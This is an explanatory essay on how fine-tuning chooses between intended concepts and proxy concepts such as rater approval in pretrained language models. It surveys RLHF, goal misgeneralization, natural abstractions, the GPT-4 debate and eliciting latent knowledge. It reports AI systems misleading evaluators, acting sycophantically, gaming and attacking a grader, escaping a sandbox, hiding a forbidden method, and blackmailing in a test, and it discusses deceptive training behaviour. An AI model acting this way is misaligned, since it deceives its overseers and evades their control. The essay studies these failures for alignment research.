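# Intended and proxy concepts in pretrained models

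## What are intended and proxy concepts, and why does pretraining matter to the choice between them?

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict a large and varied body of human writing. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further towards a particular behaviour, such as answering questions truthfully or doing what a user asks. The intended concept is the one the developers want the model to act on. A proxy concept is a different concept that agrees with the intended one on most training examples. For example, "what a rater will approve" agrees with "what is true" as long as raters approve true answers and reject false ones. A model that has learned to act on the proxy does well until it meets a conflict example, where the two concepts lead to different answers.

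Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. So developers write neither the intended concept nor the proxy into the model. After pretraining, a model probably has some grasp of what people want, because so much writing is about that. It has probably also learned what pleases a reviewer and what makes a claim look solid. Fine-tuning therefore starts with concepts of both kinds, and it is not obvious whether this favors the intended concepts or the proxies.

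### The stages of training

During pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, and eventually plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model also produced the correct name, but it had not learned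 to respond with just the answer.

Most of that habit comes from supervised fine-tuning. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of chosen examples, typically a question followed by a good answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym.

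Their remedy was to train on human judgements. They showed hired labelers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. From these comparisons they trained a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra output that gives a single number, the score $r$. For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y_1$ and a rejected summary $y_0$, the loss that training reduces is

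$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two summaries get equal scores, the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred one scores two points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. The formula has no term for quality. It contains only the labeler's choice, and any concept that predicts the choice will lower the loss.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting away from the supervised model:

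$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the summary, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. This kind of training needs some constraint of this kind because the reward signal is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective".

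A grader is anything that scores a model's output, such as a person, a reward model, a set of tests or another language model. In the newest kind of reinforcement learning, the grader is a program. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts preference tuning, where the grader is a learned model, with training against a unit test or an exact-match check. Replacing a person with a program does not remove the gap between intended and proxy concepts, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

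On what Lambert calls the elicitation view, fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. The split of computing between the two stages once fit this view. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, after 2.8 million for pretraining. Lambert thinks the view will hold only for light fine-tuning, because developers now devote a growing share of their computing to reinforcement learning. Where the elicitation view is right, fine-tuning selects among concepts the model already has, though heavier training may also build or reshape them.

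### The agent that ran right

A model can select the wrong concept and still keep all its skills. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random reachable places, the agent still got past the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

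This is called goal misgeneralization. The model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent would have died or got stuck. Goal misgeneralization can be hard to detect from scores, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and suggested that the small difference may arise because the standard agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

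Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must be varied enough to teach real skill, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not later. Most interesting tasks meet both conditions, so we can't use them to predict which goal the agent will learn. That also depends on the learner's inductive biases, which may favor a proxy because it uses simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. How easily a learner can extract and use a feature (its availability) can then matter as much as how well the feature predicts the label (its predictivity).

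Conflict examples in training can fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere. But in a maze game, an agent that had learned to head for the top right corner instead of the cheese kept relying on the corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region in training.

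It is also hard to say what the agent learned. "Move right" explains its behaviour, but so does "move to the tall wall", and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to favour the first explanation. Several goals can fit the agent's behaviour in training, and a single test may rule out only some of them. This is why researchers are interested in examining a model's internals.

### What it means for a model to represent a concept

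Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers assume that a concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

A linear probe tests for this. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as true and false sentences, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites 2017 work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio as an influential early use of such probes. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with the label and that a weighted sum can extract. Failure is weaker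 evidence, because the information may be there in another form. A good score also needs checking, since a flexible enough probe can fit noise. As one check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much better it does on the real ones.

Information can be present in a model without affecting what the model does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three internal units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output is a weighted sum of these units, with weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but deleting that unit would not change the output.

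To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers change its activations and observe its behaviour. In steering, they add or subtract a direction, often computed by taking the average activation over examples of one behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of its opposite. For example, subtracting the average for requests that a model fulfils from the average for matched requests that it refuses gives a refusal direction. Moving the activations along this direction can make the model refuse more or less. Barez and colleagues take a consistent effect of this kind as evidence that the representation influences the behaviour. They add that a direction found on one task may fail on another, and that a single steering change can disturb several features. Researchers can also remove information from the activations, but if the behaviour does not change, the model may hold a second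 copy of that information.

A successful probe for truth in a pretrained model shows that the model has a representation of the intended concept that fine-tuning can use, but not that fine-tuning will make the model's answers depend on that representation rather than on a proxy.

### A summariser whose raters have not read the report

Suppose a company fine-tunes a pretrained model to summarise long reports. The raters it hires to score the summaries have no time to read the reports, so they read only the title page and the summary. Their scores fit at least four concepts of a good summary: one that is faithful to the report, one that gives readers what they need, one that the rater will approve, or one that looks correct.

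When a report is easy, with a title page that states the main finding accurately and no surprises in the text, the same forty words can be faithful, useful, welcome to the rater and correct in appearance. A high mark for those words supports all four concepts equally.

Suppose a council officer is deciding whether to buy new boiler controls for eighty schools, and reads a sixty-page report on a trial of the controls in twelve others. The title page gives an 11% fall in gas use. Page 41 shows that the whole fall came from three schools that had their roofs insulated in the same winter, and that the other nine used as much gas as before. The report makes no recommendation. A rater has ninety seconds to assess the report, using a checklist that includes a headline figure and a recommendation.

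| Concept the model acts on | Summary it writes |
|---|---|
| Faithful to the report | Gas use fell by 11% on average. The whole fall came from three schools insulated that winter; the other nine showed no change. |
| What the reader needs | The trial gives no reason to buy the controls. Schools where nothing else changed saved no gas. |
| What looks correct | The new controls cut gas use by 11% across twelve schools in one winter. |
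| What the rater will approve | The new controls cut gas use by 11% across twelve schools. The report recommends wider installation. |

The developers would accept either of the top two concepts. Stiennon and colleagues in effect combined them when they defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. The bottom two would mislead the officer, but they lead to different behavior if a rater who has read page 41 takes over. A model that acts on approval will then change its summary, while one that acts on looking correct to a hurried reader will not.

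Something close to this happened in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where OpenAI researchers trained a summariser on labelers' choices and got a model that mostly copied. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred its output to the human-written reference summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Copying is very easy to check, so a labeler who looks mainly for copying can work fast. The proxy did little damage to accuracy, since a copied sentence usually stays true. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising labelers closely, with detailed instructions and regular feedback, until labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

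That remedy requires raters who can judge the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to assess answers about passages of some 5,000 tokens. After the model was trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model built from ordinary users' preferences, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but their correctness hardly changed. Using a language model as the judge does not solve the problem either. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), ChatGPT judged an ordinary supervised model's summaries better overall than those of a model trained for factual consistency. The preferred summaries contained excessive detail, some of which the model trained for consistency left out, reducing the risk of error.

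Sycophancy is a closely related proxy. If the council officer mentions having campaigned for the controls, a model that acts on "what this person wants to hear" will keep the 11% and drop page 41. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement: endorsing a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. They also describe how it could arise even without flaws in the data. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will favor answers that agree with them, and a model may learn a general link between agreement and reward.

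In CoinRun the coin was worth 10 points wherever it lay, so every level with a moved coin pushed the agent towards the intended goal. The summariser's reward comes from raters instead. If the company adds more reports like the boiler trial and keeps the same raters, the added marks will favour the proxies in the bottom rows of the table, which will then fit the training data better than the intended concepts do. Better-informed raters would help, but a model that tracks approval would still earn high marks from them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes the general point that a model following the grader and a model following the intended objective behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

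The summariser may be better off in another respect. Reinforcement learning agents in games traditionally start from random parameters, so such an agent has to learn both "coin" and "right" from the game itself. The summariser has read many reports and summaries before it receives its first mark. Faithfulness may even be a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners arrive at because it is so useful for prediction. If so, a modest amount of fine-tuning might be enough to select it. But the summariser has also read sales copy and advice on exam technique and pleasing a busy boss. If pretraining supplies all of these concepts, it is unclear whether it makes the intended one easier to select.

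## Why might pretraining supply the intended concept?

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what would happen if deep learning carried on as it was, with researchers trying architectures and keeping whatever worked. He thought there was only about a 10% chance that this would produce an AI that pursues human values. But his argument explains how a pretrained model might learn the intended concept in a form that fine-tuning can use, and later hopeful accounts share much of it.

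### Finding values inside a model

Suppose someone simulated every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict all the behavior that the people's values cause, because the simulated molecules would carry those values just as the real ones do. But to read the values off the simulation, or tell another program to pursue them, someone would also need what Wentworth calls the embedding, a specification of how the values are laid out in the low-level model. Any model that predicts the human world well enough will contain human values somewhere. The hard part is identifying them, because predictive power alone does not provide the embedding.

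A molecular simulation of a forest contains every tree, but it has no component that represents the concept "tree". Neural networks trained for prediction do have a neuron, a channel or a direction in the activations of a few neurons that responds when a tree is present. This happens across a fair variety of architectures and datasets, so it isn't a quirk of one network.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to someone on the other side of a field, because the motion of the air in between drowns out any trace of them. A few facts about the tree survive the distance, and the concept "tree" summarises those. In *The natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), an overview of the idea, Callum McDougall describes an abstraction as a function. Let $X$ be a complicated object and $Y$ something far away that it influences.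 Then $f(X)$ is a good abstraction of $X$ if it keeps everything about $X$ that still helps to predict $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

If $X$ is a star and $Y$ is the path of a planet, $f$ can reduce the star to a point with a mass. The function takes only $X$, so the same summary also works for other planets and for comets. An abstraction is natural if it stays roughly the same whichever distant thing one wants to predict. A molecular simulation doesn't need such summaries because it carries every detail forward. Real learners lack the capacity for that, so Wentworth expects them to rely on natural abstractions.

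The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this from trees to the world in general. It holds that the physical world allows such summaries, that many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same ones, and that people use these summaries in everyday thought. If so, even a very powerful AI would reason in concepts that people can understand. This could make alignment dramatically simpler, as AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* points out.

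Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that modern sailors would struggle to follow, which counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, that there is a single correct set of concepts. McDougall reports a weaker version, due to John Maxwell, in which there are many useful abstractions but few enough that an AI would probably learn the human ones among others. This may be enough for fine-tuning, since the intended concept only has to be somewhere in the model, but it also leaves more room for rival concepts.

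The evidence McDougall collected is mixed and comes mostly from image models. CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with text, has a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him and the written word "spider". But a neuron in another network responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs. Image classifiers also tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. McDougall attributes such failures to small networks and to training on still pictures. McDougall also cites a conjecture by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that concepts are most confused in models of middling strength, become clearer as models near human level and may become alien beyond that.

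Different learners can converge on a concept that is not a human one. Researchers trained image classifiers on data that kept only patterns that are meaningless to people, and the classifiers still did well on ordinary images, even when their architecture differed from that of the network used to find the patterns. McDougall expects AI concepts to match human ones to the extent that the AI's data and background knowledge match ours. By that reasoning, language models are more likely to learn human concepts, because their data consist largely of things people chose to write down.

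### From trees to human values

Wentworth gave a probability of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He based this estimate on the view that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Human values look like poor candidates for a simple embedding because they are a jumble of heuristics that happened to help people's ancestors reproduce, but Wentworth answers that trees also evolved and are just as messy inside.

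Suppose pretrained models already represent human values, and developers then train one on data about what people want. Such data are at best a proxy for those values. But the model can score well by using the representation it already has, so it can end up relying on an accurate concept even though the data are flawed.

A reviewer of the post gave the analogy of someone who doesn't speak your language pointing to two power outlets in turn. You would take them to mean power outlets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver, although both descriptions fit. Two examples are enough because the concept of a power outlet comes to mind much more readily.

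Another reviewer restated the argument using learning theory. Let $K(v)$ be the length of the shortest description of human values from scratch, and $K(v \mid m)$ the length of the shortest description for someone who already has the pretrained model $m$. A learner needs more labelled examples to find a concept with a longer description. If $K(v \mid m)$ is much smaller than $K(v)$, pretraining removes the need for most of those examples. The reviewer noted that it can't remove the need for all of them. The learner also still needs an assumption about how the labels relate to what people value, and that assumption can be wrong.

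### The noise window

The process that produces the labels has its own regular patterns. For the summariser of school reports, that process was a rater with ninety seconds, a title page and a checklist. A learner that modelled this process would predict the labels better than one that relied on faithfulness. Wentworth's route to alignment therefore needs data good enough for the learner to tell that human values explain them, but too noisy for it to work out how the raters produced them. He says that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

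The width of the window depends on how much data there is and what kind of errors it contains. If faithfulness predicts 90% of the raters' choices and the checklist predicts 95%, the checklist will be ahead by one on average after 20 choices, which could easily be luck, and by about 100 after 2,000. So developers who collect more marks from the same raters may close the window. Random slips do not have this effect, because they contain no pattern to learn. Mistakes that raters repeat every time do, and raters who work from a shared checklist will probably make them.

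Wentworth expects that most of the objectives people train on are so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. Developers might still reach the window by trial and error if they try several objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. But the proxy problem then recurs in the choice among systems, because developers are selecting the ones that appear to work. This is the main way Wentworth would expect the plan to fail, and he calls it deception, whether or not the system intends anything.

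He put the chance of alignment by this route at 10–20% if the pretrained model has a simple embedding of human values. Multiplying this by the 70% chance of that condition gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10% in the short term. For the long term, he suggested perhaps half that. The first aligned system would have to help align its successors, and nobody could be sure that it was aligned.

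McDougall cited these low odds and was sceptical of the process himself. An important reason, he wrote, is that an AI that can form a concept of human values can probably also form a concept of what people say about their values, and the second concept would fit human feedback better.

### Values and the things people care about

Wentworth later remarked that nearly everyone he had discussed the post with had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about things such as trees, cars and other people, and not about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He is much less confident that the values themselves are natural abstractions, because values differ between cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree. In a comment on McDougall's overview, he explained that 70% had been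 his probability that both the claim about inputs and the hypothesis itself were true, and that he would now say at least 85%. Readers' confusion is understandable, since the original post attaches the 70% to an embedding of human values.

The correction affects the later steps of the argument more than the earlier ones. A model with good concepts of schools, gas bills and insulation has the component concepts for what the council officer wants to know. It may still lack a compact representation of how the officer weighs a saving against the cost of the controls, in which case fine-tuning has no such representation to reuse. Wentworth answers that values don't have to be natural abstractions, as long as they have a short description given the many natural abstractions a system has already learned, so that $K(v \mid m)$ is small. That could well be true, but it no longer follows from the example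 of the tree.

Language models may learn the intended concept even if the hypothesis is false. The reviewer who discussed power outlets pointed out that a model trained on text has seen people use the phrase "human values" and will have built some concept of it. The reviewer was not very reassured by this, because people use the phrase in contradictory ways. An AI that maximised "human values" in the sense people use in the average YouTube video would probably produce a lot of performative virtue and do little to improve the world. The reviewer had more hope for narrower concepts, such as trying to do what one's programmer wants or following human norms, which are also closer to what developers fine-tune for. "What this user wants" concerns one person at a time, so it avoids some of the disagreement between cultures that made Wentworth doubtful about values in general.

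A concept already learned in pretraining could also help prevent goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent had to learn its goal from the game's own levels, and it learned a stand-in for the coin. McDougall argues that if a pretrained model already has an accurate concept of the intended goal, training is more likely to settle on that concept, or something basically correct, than on an approximation that leads to different behavior in use. The argument applies best to imprecise versions of the intended concept, such as a notion of faithfulness that covers the headline figure but not page 41. It applies less well to approval, which is a different concept and may be just as precise.

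McDougall adds that an accurate concept might even make deception more likely. A model that understands exactly what its training rewards has the knowledge it needs to behave well in training for its own reasons. One commenter concluded the opposite, that a more accurate concept makes the model more likely to have the right goal from the start. Both effects could be real, and we can't tell from the natural abstraction hypothesis which is larger, because it concerns the concepts a learner has, not the ones it acts on.

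### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

All of this was a forecast in 2020. By 2023 GPT-4 was answering ethical questions sensibly and following instructions as users meant them, and people began to argue about what that showed. The main exchange followed Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett addressed the essay to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long regarded alignment as extremely difficult.

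Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a story about a genie. Your mother is in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far away from it. The genie throws her out, because the wish left out nearly everything you cared about. Soares made a similar point with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

Barnett took such stories to be partly about the problem of specifying human values in a usable form. Solving it requires a function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A system could understand human values without providing such a function, because it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4 did provide one to anyone who typed in a question, and its judgment was close to that of an average person. Barnett concluded that this problem had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI's researchers should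 become somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people will approve of. He distinguished an AI's predictive model from its preferences, and said that MIRI's arguments were always about the preferences. He said a good predictive model helps only as much as smooth ball bearings would help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of the detail has to get into the AI's preferences, by a method that is unreliable even for simple goals.

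A third participant restated the disagreement in a way that Barnett accepted. If values are complex, the right values for a system are a small target that training is unlikely to hit by chance. But a program can now point to roughly human values with the short instruction "ask GPT what is good". The reply was that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Someone else objected that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and can share everything that system knows. This objection has some force for fine-tuning, where the same network contains both the concept of what people want and the machinery that produces the answer.

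Bensinger argued that we should expect an AI's preferences to be harder to get right than its beliefs, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A reasoning flaw that worsens an AI's predictions about human psychology will probably worsen its astrophysics too, so pressure to predict well in many fields corrects the flaw. But caring less about human welfare doesn't make an AI worse at astrophysics. His opponent answered that training can also penalize bad preferences. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, wrong preferences hurt the model's training performance as much as false beliefs do.

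Bensinger replied to this with an imaginary AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI instead wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that making diamonds will help. It makes diamonds in training and earns the same reward as an AI with the intended goal, so nothing in training selects against it. The example is contrived, but the same is true of a summariser that wants approval and believes that faithful summaries will earn it.

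Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested comparing how complex different goals are given the world model the AI already has. If the model is capable enough to represent anything that appears in web text, the question is which of the goals that do well in training is simplest to point to inside it. In the notation used earlier, GPT-4's ethical competence is evidence that $K(v \mid m)$ is small. Predicting what fine-tuning will select also requires knowing $K(p \mid m)$ for each proxy $p$, which we can't infer from GPT-4's success.

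It is also unclear how anyone could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and isn't motivated by them. One participant asked the sceptics what evidence they had for this claim from the model's inner workings, and argued that success in steering a model's behaviour, such as making it less sycophantic, is evidence about its motivations. Vojta Kovarik, who shared much of MIRI's outlook, conceded that current language models care about our preferences. He thought the difficulty was making powerful AIs care robustly, which includes generalising correctly and not just maximising human approval.

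That seems a better place for the disagreement. Most of the behaviour that impressed Barnett came from ordinary requests, and only examples where what users want conflicts with what raters approve could show which of the two GPT-4 was acting on.

A year after publishing *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett stood by its content but regretted his careless wording. His narrower restatement was that many people around 2015 had expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, and language models usually don't behave like that. One reviewer judged that the discussion had essentially failed to make progress. Another thought that nearly everyone had changed their mind without noticing. This reviewer argued that in 2007 it had seemed impossible to extract even approximate human values into a convenient form without first building something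 lethal, and by 2023 people were doing it every day.

### Restatements since 2025

More recent versions of the hopeful case rely mainly on how language models behave and little on natural abstraction. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that "intent-alignment is basically happening", and said he was fairly but not fully convinced of it. He described current models as really nice and somewhat naive. *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, quotes him as saying that pretraining on human data yields something that understands human values "fairly innately". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the "vast range of humanlike motivations" that models inherit from pretraining. Amodei's phrase describes motivations, not just understanding, but it doesn't imply that the motivations are good.

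*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) contrasts today's models with the problem as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2014. A programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have had to define happiness in terms that came down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. A language model doesn't need such a definition because it has learned from text how people use the word. In one of the essay's examples, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and the model works out, without a rule written by a programmer, that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

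The essay adds that pretraining leaves open which values a model will act on, including whether it will answer politely or at all. Fine-tuning has to settle this, and the essay's first example of success is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By their judgment, a small amount of further training therefore improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, as one would expect if the model had already learned the useful concepts. But a model that had learned to please evaluators would also have done well on this measure. The essay calls the problem tractable but unsolved, and describes alignment in language models as brittle, because it is easy to get around with deliberate tricks and can fail even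 without them.

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) is the fullest of these restatements. Its central claim is that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas such as help and harm relate. To continue a conversation convincingly, a model must learn that a promise binds the speaker and that an accusation calls for a response. Fine-tuning then selects within this prior, so it does not have to create norms from nothing.

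The essay describes two observations that would count against this view. The first is that base models are no more likely to behave like humans under some prompts than under others. The second is that fine-tuning aligns an agent trained without human-made data as readily as it aligns a language model. The first test is very easy to pass, since base models respond strongly to how a prompt is framed. The second would be more informative, but it compares a model that has human concepts with one that has none. A model would pass both tests even if pretraining had supplied the intended concept and the proxies in equal measure.

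Cosmos Institute also answers a version of Yudkowsky's objection. Being able to play a saint and a villain equally well doesn't make an actor a saint, and a model that can simulate every kind of person isn't bound by the norms it simulates. Cosmos Institute accepts this but replies that the model has still absorbed the normative structure that makes fine-tuning work. This explains why fine-tuning can select a good character, but it could select a bad one for the same reason.

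The essay's own evidence supports this. In April 2026, Anthropic described its model Mythos as its most aligned so far. In testing, Mythos had broken out of a restricted environment, attacked another model that was grading its work, and redone a task by a permitted method to hide that it had used a forbidden one. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponds to desperation. They traced it largely to pretraining, and when they strengthened it, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. Cosmos Institute regards such failures as human, like the shortcuts of an employee under pressure, and hopes that better supervision and incentives will reduce them as they do in people. It says that models inherit "all of us", including bluffing, concealment and sycophancy.

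## Why might pretraining supply concepts of approval just as readily?

Much of what people write responds to what someone else said or did. Teachers comment on essays, diners review restaurants, and committees explain why they turned down a grant. To predict this text, a model has to predict what the writer will praise, which isn't always what deserves praise. Similarly, to predict what a fictional character will say, a model has to account for the character's beliefs, even those the story has shown to be false. For example, the inspector in a detective novel may be sure the gardener is guilty after the reader has learned that he is innocent.

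The same pretraining pressure that may give a model a concept of what people want should also give it concepts of what people say, believe, praise and mark as correct. Fine-tuning could reuse any of these as easily as it could reuse the intended concept.

### What people say about values

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes a route to alignment in which fine-tuning settles on human values because the pretrained model already represents them. A commenter on the post raised the same objection as McDougall, that a concept of what people say about values would fit their feedback better than a concept of the values themselves. The commenter added that a model would probably have several such concepts, each for a different group.

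If ten rival concepts each had an independent 20% chance of fitting the labels better than human values do, the probability that at least one did would be 89%. The chances aren't independent, because the views of different groups overlap, but each extra rival still makes it more likely that one fits better than the intended concept. Wentworth basically agreed with the objection. He said it was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, and that it was more or less the source of his 10–20% estimate.

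His partial defence is that natural abstractions are sparse, with few lying very close together, so a learner that gets near human values has few close neighbours to confuse with them. He admitted this isn't obvious and that he wasn't ready to write up the argument. He also conceded that most simple proxies probably have some natural abstraction closer to them than human values. If the labels record what people on Twitter call ethical, for example, the closest abstraction probably has to do with signalling. Sparsity therefore helps only if the labels already lie closer to human values than to any rival. If they lie closer to approval, sparsity could lead the learner to approval instead.

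### The translator and the simulator

The same problem arises for plain matters of fact, where nobody has to define human values. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted footage people like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would see nothing wrong. But the predictor can't predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond unless its internal state somehow reflects the tampering, so the information people need is inside the model.

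To extract it, developers could train a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer and hope it stays honest in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. They suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, giving what is at that point. One reporter, the direct translator, finds the points that contain the diamond and answers according to which of the human's categories they fall under.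 The other, the human simulator, uses only the footage and the actions, which a person could observe, and gives the answer a person would reach from them.

Write $z$ for the predictor's full internal state and $o(z)$ for the part of it that describes what a person would observe. Let $T$ be the translation into human concepts, and $H$ the process by which a person draws conclusions from observations. The two reporters then answer

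$$\text{translator: } T(z) \qquad\qquad \text{simulator: } H(o(z))$$

The labels come from people who watched the footage, so every label is $H(o(z))$. Wherever people can tell what happened, $T(z) = H(o(z))$ and both reporters have the same loss. Their answers differ when the AI finds a plan too sophisticated for people to follow, because the translator gives the correct answer while the simulator gives the one a person would believe.

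The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies this to chatbots. If the people who write the training answers make no mistakes, training rewards a model equally for telling the truth and for telling questioners what they think is true. Which of the two it learns may depend on some inscrutable feature of the model, or on chance. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help, because a model that gives the answer most likely to be believed would also say yes.

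### Which reporter is simpler?

If both reporters fit the labels, training may produce the simpler one, which at first seems to be the translator. It needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons about the world. If the translator has to answer just one kind of question, a few definitions are enough.

Christiano and colleagues answer that the simulator's size depends only on the human's model of the world, while the translator's size grows as the predictor's concepts get further from the human's. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The translator can be fairly small if the predictor models the room as solid bodies. If it models the room as molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer makes the translator larger, while the simulator stays the same size.

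They give an exact example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only how many cells are live in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they describe the world as a handful of object types that move, flicker or decay. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each type of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes less extra space as the objects get bigger, so it is simpler than the translator when the objects are large enough.

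The translator might still be faster. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the translator can look up the answer, whereas the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the footage. Christiano and colleagues found a preference for speed more promising than one for simplicity, though they couldn't show that the training questions would be hard enough for the difference in speed to matter. A preference for speed can also backfire. For example, a robber might tamper with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and plan to steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter under pressure to answer early can therefore report what people will believe instead of working out what happens to the diamond.

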